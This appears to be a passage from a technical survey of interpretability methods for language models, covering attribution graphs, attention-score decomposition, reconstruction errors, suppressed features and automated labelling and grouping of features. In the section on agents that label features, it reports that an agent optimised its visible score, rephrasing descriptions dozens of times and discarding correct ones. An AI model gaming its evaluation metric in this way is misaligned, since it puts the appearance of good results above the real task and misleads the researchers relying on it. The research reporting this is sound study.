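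Corrections like this may well be right, but someone who looks long enough for a common theme can probably find one in many random collections of texts. One way to check is to apply the same procedure to random mixtures of neurons, which shouldn't have a single job. If they seem to have one nearly as often as real neurons do, the procedure finds single jobs too easily. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) included random directions as a baseline for its analysis of what neurons compute. It also tested descriptions in several ways, including whether they can be used to predict when a neuron will be active. It concludes that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. The paper is a more formal test than the essay, but it isn't an independent replication, because Cammarata is a co-author and all the co-authors work at Goodfire.

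The closest thing to independent support is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by two researchers at Anthropic, one of whom did the work in the company's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream on a given text. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model responds to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the token "John" in both cases.

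This measure is less demanding than Cammarata's, because a neuron can pass even if it adds unrelated concepts on different texts. It may still be more useful for an attribution graph, which covers only one prompt, because an analyst needs to know what the neuron contributed on that prompt. The usual labels may not help with this. For example, the existing automatic description of the "John" neuron doesn't mention John.

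Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. In a neuron graph, a step such as "Texas" may therefore be interpretable but still consist of dozens of nodes.

Neurons have shown some practical value too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

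### What the critics dispute

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. In *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, Chris Potts of Stanford University dismisses the essay as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center adds that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how top models work internally.

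Nanda also doubts that labels for single neurons could ever guarantee a complete picture. In an example the Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. This is a strong objection to interpreting a model from a list of labeled neurons, but a weaker one to attribution graphs, which are meant to show how units act together. However, a graph covers only one prompt, so it wouldn't reveal a combination that occurs only on other prompts.

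The dispute over superposition matters less for tracing than it might seem. Concepts could overlap in the residual stream even if every neuron had one clear role. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 14,336 neurons in each layer, and all of them add to a stream of only 4,096 numbers, so their contributions have to overlap. A tracing program can still separate them because it can compute exactly what each neuron added.

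Neurons therefore seem a sensible starting point for a conversation map, especially for a model without transcoders. There is still little evidence that they produce complete and readable graphs. A direct test would be to trace the same prompts on the same model with CLT features and with neurons, and compare how well each graph predicts the effects of interventions.

### Models trained with few connections

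Developers could also make the model itself easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most weights, the numbers that connect one unit to the next, are zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, so circuits have few edges even before pruning. For several simple tasks, they found small circuits whose parts often matched natural concepts. Neuronpedia lists the models in its public catalogue.

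But sparser weights also make a model less capable. Larger models reduce this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The Llama model that Arora and colleagues traced has on the order of a hundred times as many. Gao and colleagues also have preliminary results on using sparse models to explain existing ordinary models, which would matter more for tracing today's chatbots.

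Ordinary models may be moving a little in the same direction. Arora and colleagues point to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many MLP blocks. They suggest that gated neurons may also let a model store more concepts without becoming less sparse. Developers adopted both designs to improve performance, so any gain in readability would require nothing extra.

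## What the graphs leave out: attention, reconstruction errors and suppressed features

Attribution graphs made of transcoder features contain reconstruction errors. They also don't show why an attention head read from one token and not another, and they leave out any feature whose inactivity is the reason for the answer. Tracing neurons instead, as *ADAG* does, removes the reconstruction errors but leaves the other two gaps.

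### What fixed attention patterns hide

An attention head has two parts. The query–key (QK) part sets how much each token position takes from each earlier one, and the output–value (OV) part determines what information the head moves between them. An attribution graph traces the OV part and treats the result of the QK part as fixed.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In the graph, edges run from the "Sally" features at the first mention directly to the "say Sally" features and the logit. The graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because the name was in the prompt, which a reader could have guessed, but not why the model picked that word rather than "visiting".

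Earlier research on tiny models with only attention layers suggests an answer. These models have induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current word (here "Aunt") and copy what came after it. Older methods could show this, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their own method might be a step backwards in this case.

The gap is more serious for a multiple-choice question. The researchers asked the model what year World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answered "B", and the graph traces this answer mainly to the letter in front of 1945. It doesn't show how the model chose 1945, so a user can't tell from the graph whether the model recalled the date or guessed.

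The researchers searched further and found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer, but the researchers could only conjecture how they directed attention to option B. The model might instead have tagged "B" and "1945" as belonging together and used the tag to find the letter.

Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless". For their case studies they chose prompts where attention wasn't central, so the published successes partly reflect this choice. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still holds the attention patterns fixed, and notes that its edge values are exact but don't include a feature's effect on where the model attends.

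### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

To set its attention pattern, a head multiplies the residual stream at each position by one matrix to get a "query" and by another to get a "key". The score for position q attending to an earlier position k is the product of the query at q and the key at k:

score(q, k) = x(q)ᵀ W x(k)

Here x(q) and x(k) are the residual streams at the two positions, and W combines the head's two matrices. The softmax function then turns the scores for q and all earlier positions into shares that add up to 1.

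Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain these scores with features. They use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of active features, plus a constant and an error. When they put both sums into the formula and multiply out, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score(q, k) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W gⱼ) + terms with constants and errors

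The aᵢ are the activations of the features at the query position and the fᵢ are their vectors, while bⱼ and gⱼ are the same for the key position. The researchers call this QK attribution. The table below shows how the second "Aunt" might attend to "Sally", with invented features and numbers:

| Feature at the second "Aunt" | With "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally" | With "first name" at "Sally" |
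|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| "A name comes next" | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The four terms add up to a score of 4.0, and two of them account for 3.5. Each feature's contribution depends on its partner, so features don't have separate scores, and every pair needs its own term. With a hundred active features at each position, one score has 10,000 terms. In a text of 300 tokens, a head can attend at 45,150 pairs of positions, so it would have about 450 million terms. Kamath and colleagues therefore inspect only the heads and positions that matter for a particular edge, and list the largest terms first.

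Even a complete list for one score wouldn't fully explain the attention pattern, because softmax divides attention among all the positions. If "Sally" has a score of 3 and two other tokens have a score of 1 each, "Sally" gets 79 percent of the attention. If the other two also had a score of 3, "Sally" would get 33 percent, even though its own score hadn't changed. A full explanation also has to include why the head didn't attend elsewhere. The method calculates the terms for every position, including the negative ones, but a person still has to find the important negative ones.

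### Finding the heads behind an edge

The researchers also have to know which heads to inspect. In a graph made with transcoders, an edge can span many layers and combine a huge number of routes. If each layer has 16 heads and a signal can pass through any one of them or skip the layer, ten layers allow 17¹⁰ routes, or about two trillion.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features in the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. They can then calculate a "head loading", the part of an edge that one head contributes:

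loading(h) = a(s) × a(t) × ( v(t)ᵀ M(h) v(s) ) × p(h)

In this formula, a(s) and a(t) are the activations of the source and target features, and v(s) and v(t) are their vectors. M(h) is the fixed matrix that head h applies to what it carries, and p(h) is the share of the head's attention that goes to the source's position.

However, these graphs lose the main advantage of transcoders. Without a transcoder to bridge the MLP, one feature's effect on another through an MLP layer is no longer linear, so an edge may be hard to interpret or hold only for the exact prompt being studied. The researchers also tried two methods that keep the transcoders and add trained features for the attention layers. In both, errors built up from layer to layer, and error nodes dominated the resulting graphs.

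### What the heads turned out to do

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found a two-stage mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. At "Sally", some heads attend to "Aunt" because features for a first name match features for a title that precedes one, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." These heads pass on the information that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and the names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they copy "Sally".

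To test this, the researchers took the heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads, and removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only from the calculation of these heads' attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. When they also held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. They suspect that heads in later layers normally take over when earlier ones stop attending to the name. A program that switched off one head at a time could therefore wrongly label every head as unimportant.

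On the question about the war, the relevant heads generally tend to attend to "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers suppressed these features on option B and injected them into option A or C, and the changes in the model's answer supported this account. They could only partly explain where the "correct answer" features come from. In the graph, features for 1945 as the end of the war appear to combine with features for "end of World War 2" in the question, but error nodes hide the connections between these tokens.

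In another test, the researchers asked the model to answer yes or no to whether a banana is yellow. They found that one set of attention heads attends from the colour word to "banana" when the two fit, and another set does so when they don't. They had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and then compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. When "red" replaced "yellow", the features at "banana" changed somewhat, but not in a way that explained the opposite answer. The difference was in which heads carried the signal, which an ordinary attribution graph doesn't show because it adds all heads together in each edge.

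When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from yes to no. The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, again without clear evidence that the model had first worked out the sum. If this pattern is general, a chatbot asked to confirm a result may check whether the result looks plausible rather than recalculate it, and its reply could read the same either way.

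Kamath and colleagues call these case studies their first attempts. They picked the prompts themselves, so the results don't show how many of the previously useless graphs the method would make useful. They also didn't examine the role of word position, which would matter if a text mentioned several aunts.

They label attention heads by what the heads do on one prompt, and expect them to have other roles elsewhere. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) introduced an interactive tool for investigating attention heads, modelled on displays that show when a feature or neuron is active across many texts. The tool should make the labels more reliable, but it also gives a human analyst more to look at.

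### Replacing the attention layers too

Attention heads may be poor units to trace, for the same reason that researchers gave up on neurons. One head can do several jobs, and several heads can share one job, which researchers call attention superposition. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a trained substitute for attention layers called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). Lorsa breaks an attention layer into many simpler units, roughly as a transcoder does for an MLP layer. The researchers found that some of these units were cleaner and more specific versions of known types of head, including induction heads.

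*Bridging the Attention Gap* (2026), by Shu and colleagues, combines Lorsas with transcoders, so that sparsely active trained units replace both parts of every layer. The work comes from OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai. The team calls the result a complete replacement model on the page for its software library, *Llamascopium*.

Anyone can try the method on Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the graphs show attention units as triangles and transcoder features as circles. When a user selects a triangle, the site lists the pairs of features that contributed most to where the unit attends. It also ranks single features by their total contribution, which is quicker to read because two positions with a hundred features each give at most 200 single features but 10,000 pairs. Neuronpedia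 has redrawn the Dallas graph this way, so a reader can look up why attention carried information from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt.

Kamath and colleagues keep the model's own attention heads and add an explanation of their scores, a method they have shown works on a commercial model. A complete replacement model uses attention units that may be easier to interpret, but these add another approximation of the original model. Errors built up when Kamath and colleagues used trained substitutes for attention layers, so complete replacement models could have the same problem, especially for models with many layers.

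Lorsas have also been wasteful to train, because a substantial fraction of their parameters end up "dead", contributing nothing. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) suggests that this is partly because the parameters start at random values, while attention outputs occupy only a small part of the available space. When the researchers set the starting values from the original heads, far fewer parameters were dead and the reconstruction improved.

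Another way to avoid millions of pairs is to look for a few broader components. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small sets of directions in the queries and keys that represent one kind of information, such as a word's category or which items belong together. It then calculates how much each component adds to an attention score and how much of the score remains unexplained. A program that builds maps automatically could use that remainder to mark every link whose attention it can't account for.

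Developers could also retrain a model to use less attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this with GPT-2, a small, old language model. To account for 90 percent of an average edge, the retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original. In the graph for "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads were enough, down from more than forty. Computing a graph took several minutes instead of several hours. But these graphs describe the retrained model, so they can explain a chatbot's replies only if its developer deploys that version.

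### When a trace ends in errors

An error node has no inputs, so a trace stops when it reaches one. Usually enough other paths remain, but on unusual text they may not. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for harmful software, scrambling the letters of some words in the request. The model refused, and features related to refusal were active where its reply began. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell what in the request triggered the refusal.

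They don't find this surprising, since a transcoder learns from typical text and the request was far from typical. But people trying to get past a model's safeguards often use strange text, so error nodes may be most common in the conversations that a safety auditor most needs to understand. Ordinary chats also contain typing errors, pasted tables and fragments of code, though these probably have a milder effect.

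A transcoder can't have a feature for every concept if it has fewer features than the model has concepts. Ameisen and colleagues found that adding features improved both the completeness and the replacement score, but with diminishing returns. One likely reason is that training minimises the average error, and a more precise feature for a common concept reduces this average more than a first feature for a rare one. Many of the added features therefore probably just split concepts the transcoder already covers. If scrambled words hardly occur in the training text, even a very large transcoder has little chance to learn them.

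Larger transcoders also did not make the substitute model behave more like the original. When the researchers changed the activity at one layer in both models, the effects on later layers were, if anything, slightly less similar than with smaller transcoders.

Better training has brought modest gains. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets a transcoder divide a fixed budget of active features among the layers differently depending on the text, instead of giving every layer the same number. On 100 prompts, with 360 active features per token, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008. An older type of transcoder had the second-highest replacement score despite having the worst reconstruction. It had 452 active features per token, and so more paths that avoided the error nodes. A higher score can therefore just mean that the graph has more nodes, which makes it harder to read.

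Both scores come from a model that still includes its error terms. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that a substitute should also explain the model's behaviour without error terms, so it also measures how closely the whole substitute's predictions match the original model's. Some of the substitutes it tests consist of the model's own neurons. They keep only a limited number in each layer and learn a correction for the rest.

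According to the work's subtitle, many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, a program could use neurons instead wherever the transcoder fails. The trace of the scrambled request could then continue past the point where it stopped, though the neurons active on such text might be hard to label.

Error nodes show readers where the explanation ends, but nothing in the graph marks a misleading feature label. Ameisen and colleagues count the gap between their feature descriptions and what the features really represent as another major source of error. Their descriptions are typically much too coarse to predict exactly when a feature is active.

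### Features that were switched off

Some answers depend on a feature being inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan only because features for known names and answers suppress its "can't answer" features.

An attribution graph contains only active features, so it can show partial suppression but not complete suppression, even though complete suppression has the greater effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chat format contributes 5 to the pre-activation of a "can't answer" feature with a threshold of 1. If a "known name" feature contributes −6, the total is −1 and the "can't answer" feature's activation is zero. The graph then leaves out that feature and every edge that leads to it, including the negative edge from the "known name" feature. If the "known name" feature contributes −3 instead, the total is 2, and the graph includes both the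 "can't answer" feature and the negative edge.

Ameisen and colleagues can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect that it matters, but their largest transcoder for this model has almost 30 million candidates. To narrow the search, they compared pairs of prompts, one about a known person such as Jordan and the other about an invented one, "Michael Batkin". They concentrated on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. The comparison reveals the "can't answer" features because they are active for Batkin and inactive for Jordan.

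The researchers expect such comparisons to be key to many future analyses, but the method is hard to automate because someone has to choose the second prompt. They changed the name because they suspected that the model treats known and unknown people differently. If they had changed the sport or the language of the question instead, they might have found other suppressed features and missed these. For an arbitrary user message, nobody knows in advance which change would be informative. A language model could suggest several changes, but the result would still depend on whether one of them was informative.

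The same problem affects neurons. RelP, which Arora and colleagues used to rank neurons, can give an inactive neuron a high score if it is active on the counterpart sentence. The version that suits conversations has no counterpart sentence, so it always gives inactive neurons a score of zero and leaves out suppressed ones.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest a search that needs no hypothesis, in which a program deletes one active feature at a time and records which inactive features become active. At about a hundred active features per token, this would take roughly 1,000 runs for the Dallas prompt and 30,000 for a text of 300 tokens. The search could also miss features with more than one suppressor. If two features each contributed −6 in the example above, deleting either one would still leave the total at −1.

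Looking at the transcoder's weights, independently of any prompt, doesn't solve the problem either. Many of these weights are interference, meaning that they connect unrelated features. An analyst could try to filter these out by keeping only the weights between features that are active together. But a feature that always switches another one off is never active together with it, so the filter would also remove the connections that the analyst is looking for.

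### Which gaps matter most in a long dialogue

In a long conversation, fixed attention patterns are probably the most damaging of these omissions. Suppose a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, then the capital of the state containing Oakland, and later asks the model to repeat its first answer. The graph for the new "Austin" would probably lead back to the old one, as it does for "Sally", but it wouldn't show why the model picked "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". Each further turn adds positions the model could attend to, and so more possible explanations that the graph doesn't contain.

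This ranking is an inference, because the closest measurements come from short texts. *ADAG* sampled 128 neurons from each layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and traced their activity back to the words of web documents cut off after 128 tokens. The preceding eight tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. In the first layer, the neuron that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position more than half of the time. Most of the model's layers therefore depend on attention to more distant words, even in a text of a paragraph or two. The measurements don't show how often an answer depends mainly on which of those words the model attends to.

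Reconstruction errors are probably the second most important omission. They affect every turn to some degree, and they add up when one reply depends on another. Suppressed features may matter for fewer tokens, but they could be the most important omission for an auditor who wants to know why a model didn't refuse a dangerous request, because the cause may be a refusal feature that never became active. The graph of the reply would not include that feature.

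## Labelling and grouping features automatically

After a program computes and prunes a graph, someone still has to work out what each feature does and which features play the same role on the prompt. Language models can now do both. Researchers used them for labelling first, because they wanted descriptions of single features before attribution graphs existed.

### Describing one feature

The usual method of labelling features dates from 2023, when GPT-4 was used to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. One language model, the explainer, is given texts with the tokens that activate a feature marked, and writes a description of the feature. Another, the simulator, is given only the description and some unmarked texts, and predicts how active the feature is on each token. The description's score measures how closely these predictions match the real activations.

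Delphi, a widely used program from the research group EleutherAI, scores descriptions with two simpler tests. In the detection test, a language model decides from the description whether a sentence activates the feature. If the description is "mentions of Texas", the model should accept a sentence about Houston and reject one about Paris. In the fuzzing test, Delphi highlights some of the sentence's tokens, and the model decides whether the feature is active on them.

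Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's descriptions by hand. They took the first 50 features of a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer of the small Gemma 2. A good description had to cover most of the feature's activity, fit in one or two short sentences, survive attempts to find counterexamples, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50 descriptions, or 38 percent, failed on at least one of these points:

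- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the texts that activate the feature, although the feature is really about which token comes next.
- Three were unclear or too long. One used 89 words to list days and times, where 14 words would have been enough.
- Two were wrong. For example, Delphi described a feature as responding to "short substrings" when it responds to tokens ending in "u".

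Most of the descriptions in the 38 percent were therefore incomplete or badly worded rather than false. The figure is also rough because chance alone could shift it by about 13 points in a sample of 50, and all the features came from one layer.

Failures on next-token features are probably the most harmful for attribution graphs. Delphi doesn't use information about which tokens a feature promotes, so it would probably describe the "say Austin" feature for landmarks in central Texas as a Texas feature. A program using this label would put the feature at the wrong step of the Dallas circuit.

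### Letting an agent run experiments

To avoid these failures, Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent, which is a language model that can use tools over many steps. It could look at weak activations as well as strong ones, list the tokens a feature promotes, and change the feature's activation while the model under study wrote. It could also write test sentences, including pairs that differed only in the element being tested. In one case, it wrote sentences about music videos to test whether a feature responded to the word "video", and the tests showed that the feature was about recorded evidence instead.

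On the 27 features the researchers scored for all methods, the agent averaged 81.6 percent, Delphi 83.8 percent and human experts 67.6 percent. The agent and Delphi each had the best description for 13 features, and the experts had the best for the remaining one. The experts' low average suggests that the scores may not measure whether a description is true.

The agent did no better partly because it could see its score and tried to raise it. On one feature, it tested four theories, then rephrased its description 45 times seeking a 2 percent improvement, without investigating further. It rarely used the tool for changing activations, because what it learned from that tool didn't improve its score. It sometimes found a correct description halfway through, then replaced it with a worse one. Both the agent and Delphi did worse than a simple script that tried several ways of describing a feature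 and kept the highest-scoring result.

The features themselves may also limit the scores. The best description from any method scored 91.6 percent on average for features where one token accounted for at least half of the activity, compared with 76.7 percent for features whose activity was spread over many different tokens. Strong activations often look consistent, but weaker ones, which make up more than 98 percent of all activations, are much noisier. A feature in a graph may be only weakly active on the prompt, so a label based on its strongest examples may not apply there.

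The agent is also expensive, at $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. Using it to label one of the graphs that Patel and colleagues pruned to about 585 features would cost roughly $230 to $1,000.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports better results from a similar idea. An agent starts with an ordinary description and writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched ones that shouldn't. It runs all 24 through the model and scores the description on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and how clearly the feature's activations differ between the two sets. The agent looks at the weakest scores, proposes revised descriptions and repeats the test.

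The first description of one feature was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. The agent found that this description missed the main point, that the feature responds to informal French. If two descriptions with different meanings score about equally well, the agent reports both and marks the feature as polysemantic, as it did for one that seemed to respond to both computer code and medical research.

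After up to four rounds, a revised description ranked first for 63.5 percent of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79.2 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet, though the last figure comes from only 60 features. These percentages don't show how much the revisions improved the descriptions, because the original competed against as many as four revisions. If all five descriptions were equally good and ranked at random, a revision would come first 80 percent of the time. Revisions of the same description tend to resemble each other, which lowers that figure, but even with a single revision it would be 50 percent.

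Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system can also search for features on a topic the user names, such as Spanish, by comparing activations on Spanish prompts with those on other prompts. This search is less useful for an attribution graph, because tracing has already found the features that matter for one answer, but a way to combine them is still needed.

### ADAG: grouping neurons by their causes and effects

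Delphi and the agents describe a feature's behaviour across many texts, but a graph should show the feature's role on particular prompts. *ADAG* therefore builds its descriptions from the traces. It uses the neuron graphs of Arora and colleagues and works on a set of similar prompts, such as 50 questions about state capitals.

For each neuron and each prompt, the program calculates an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers. The input attribution estimates how much of the neuron's activation comes from each token of the prompt. The output contribution estimates how much the neuron adds to each of the five most likely next tokens:

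input(i) = x(i) · ∂a/∂x(i)

output(j) = a × ∂logit(j)/∂a

Here a is the neuron's activation, x(i) is the list of numbers the model starts from at token i, and the fractions with ∂ measure how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly. On the Dallas question, a "Texas" neuron might get most of its activation from "Dallas" and raise the scores of "Austin" and "Texas".

The program then compares neurons in pairs. It measures the similarity of their input profiles, A, and of their output profiles, C. Both are cosine similarities, which are 1 for profiles with the same proportions, 0 for unrelated ones and negative for opposed ones. The program sets negative values to zero and combines the two with a harmonic mean:

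similarity = 2AC / (A + C)

The harmonic mean is low unless both numbers are high. If two neurons depend on the same words (A = 0.9) but have nearly unrelated effects (C = 0.1), their similarity is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5. If one neuron promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, C is likely to be negative, which makes the similarity zero no matter how similar their inputs are. The program averages the similarity over all prompts where both neurons appear in the graph.

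*ADAG* then applies spectral clustering, which treats the neurons as a network whose links are as strong as the neurons are similar. It gives each neuron coordinates that place strongly linked neurons close together, then divides the neurons into a fixed number of clusters. With 64 clusters on the capital questions, almost no cluster contained pairs of neurons with entirely opposite effects. Standard methods applied to the same profiles put such pairs together in 10 to 23 percent of cases and produced clusters of very uneven size. *ADAG*'s clusters still overlap a good deal, scoring only 0.19 on a measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1.

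Finally, one language model describes which tokens activate each cluster, and another describes which next tokens the cluster promotes or suppresses. Simulators make predictions from these descriptions, and each description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. The program keeps the highest-scoring descriptions, and Claude Opus 4.6 combines them into a short label.

To test the descriptions separately from the clustering, the researchers used eight groups of neurons that people had selected for the Dallas question. An expert described the same groups from the same evidence:

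| | Language model | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| What activates the group | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| What the group promotes or suppresses | 0.812 | 0.648 |

The figures are average correlations. The comparison favours the model because its score for each group was the best of 20 attempts. Only one expert took part. The averages also hide large differences. For the inputs of the "say Austin" group, the model scored 0.437 and the expert 0.665.

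The researchers then ran the whole pipeline without the groups people had made. When they switched off a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5 to 52.7 percent, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1 percent. When they switched off the cluster "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4 percent. Both results fit the labels and the two-step route that people had found by hand. But 22 of the 25 clusters they tested on this question changed the probability of "Austin" by less than three percentage points, and the labels alone don't show a user which clusters matter.

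Some of the descriptions are also poor. One cluster promotes "Florida", "Jacksonville" and the first part of "Tallahassee", but the description of its inputs mentions "Tucson", "Cedar" and "Birmingham". The short label, "Florida geography", is right only because the description of its outputs was better.

*ADAG* also works on a larger model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, where the graph for the Dallas question was cleaner. When the researchers switched off the cluster "Austin Dallas capital", the probability of "Austin" fell from nearly 100 to 2.6 percent. It fell further, to 1.0 percent, when they switched off a cluster labelled "Sacramento S-capitals". The researchers describe this as a broad cluster for capitals, so the label is much too narrow for its role on the Dallas question. The program writes one label per cluster for all 50 questions, so a label can describe what stands out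 across the set but miss what the cluster does on a particular question.

In a separate study, *ADAG* found clusters that affected how often a model gave harmful advice.

### Grouping features by their descriptions

Patel and colleagues tested how well the simplest possible method would work. They used the small Gemma 2 model and transcoder features, and used one inexpensive language model, GPT-5 mini, for all the judgements.

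GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five texts that activate it and from the tokens it promotes and suppresses most. Because it sees these tokens, it can recognise the "say X" features that Delphi misses. It then reads the prompt, the model's three most likely next tokens and the descriptions, and forms groups in three phases:

1. It takes the 50 features with the most influence, proposes groups with short names, and leaves irrelevant features out.
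2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50 and adds each one to an existing group or leaves it out. Only in rare cases does it create a new group.
3. It reviews the result, merges groups that mean the same thing on this prompt, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

The instructions for these steps are several pages long and contain much of what human analysts have learned. For example, a feature for Texas must never share a group with a feature that promotes the word "Texas", and groups about grammar are nearly always irrelevant. On the Dallas prompt, GPT-5 mini may group the neighbouring southern states together but should keep Texas separate.

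The researchers compared the results with the 15 hand-annotated circuit-tracer graphs. In the table below, the "feature test" is their test of picking the one feature out of ten that belongs to a group. In the "text test", a language model picks the five texts out of ten that activate members of the group.

| Grouping | Features grouped | Groups | Feature test | Text test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
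| Automatic, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, top 100 features | 48.5 | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Automatic, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | – | 10% | 50% |

The feature test, in which the automatic groups did clearly better, favours them in two ways. First, GPT-5 mini formed its groups from the same kind of descriptions that the test uses, while human annotators could also consider a feature's position and connections. Second, the test drew its wrong options from ungrouped features. People had left out hundreds of features, some probably related to their groups, so the wrong options for the human groups would have been harder to rule out than those for the full automatic grouping. The automatic and human groups did nearly equally well in the text test, which depends less on the descriptions. This supports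 the researchers' more modest claim that the automatic groups are about as interpretable as the human ones.

In a test on 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the unstated step and half with a country, the pipeline formed a group for that step in 97 cases. In two others, the relevant features were in the graph but GPT-5 mini hadn't grouped them, and in the last they weren't in the graph. GPT-5 mini could create a Texas group because its training data links Dallas to Texas, whatever the features show. Its instructions guard against this by requiring names that come from the features' descriptions. The interventions are better evidence that the groups reflect what the model being studied computes. Suppressing the group for the state or country made the right answer less likely, and amplifying it made the right answer more likely, even on questions that the model normally got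 wrong.

The cost is about $0.05 to $0.60 per graph and grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, because the language model has to read the evidence for each one.

On addition, the pipeline failed to find mechanisms that researchers already knew about. For about 200 sums, it produced 1,885 groups, only 12 of which had names that referred to a step in the calculation. Two-thirds were named after tokens in the prompt, such as "plus sign", and most of the rest were described only as promoting a number. The graph for 60 + 90 had groups called "year digits" and "digits and currency". Their feature test score was still 87 percent, because the groups had consistent themes that didn't explain the sum.

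The problem probably starts with the descriptions, because in most public texts a feature for numbers ending in 6 is active on dates and prices, which makes its role in addition hard to see. Ameisen and colleagues made similar mistakes when labelling features by hand, until they plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums. *ADAG* traced the same sums on Llama. For 18 + 24, it found clusters with labels such as "sums near 42", for a cluster that is active when the result is around 40 or 140. These labels come much closer to describing a mechanism. But the evidence that the clusters matter is weak, because switching off or doubling any single cluster did not change the model's top answer.

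Patel and colleagues also tried their pipeline on the neurons of the small Gemma 2. It grouped only 21.6 percent of them, compared with 60.2 percent of transcoder features, and it produced no Vermont group on a prompt about the capital of the state containing Burlington. The researchers take this as a sign that many neurons don't correspond to a clean concept. Alternatively, descriptions based on general texts may miss what a neuron does on a particular prompt, a problem attribution profiles are meant to solve.

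### Grouping features by their responses to test prompts

A feature active on "is" at the end of the Dallas prompt might respond to the word "is", or it might promote whatever comes next. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) distinguishes such cases by checking the feature's activity on other prompts. The paper uses the small Gemma 2 model with a cross-layer transcoder.

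A language model first lists the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five short test prompts about them, called probes. For Dallas, these include "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas" and "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The program records each feature's activation on every token of every probe and summarises where it peaks. Fixed rules then assign the feature to one of four roles:

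- A dictionary feature peaks on the same content word in at least 80 percent of the probes.
- A "say X" feature peaks on function words such as "is" or "the" and is in layer 7 or later.
- A relationship feature is active across much of the text without a clear peak.
- A concept feature peaks on several related content words.

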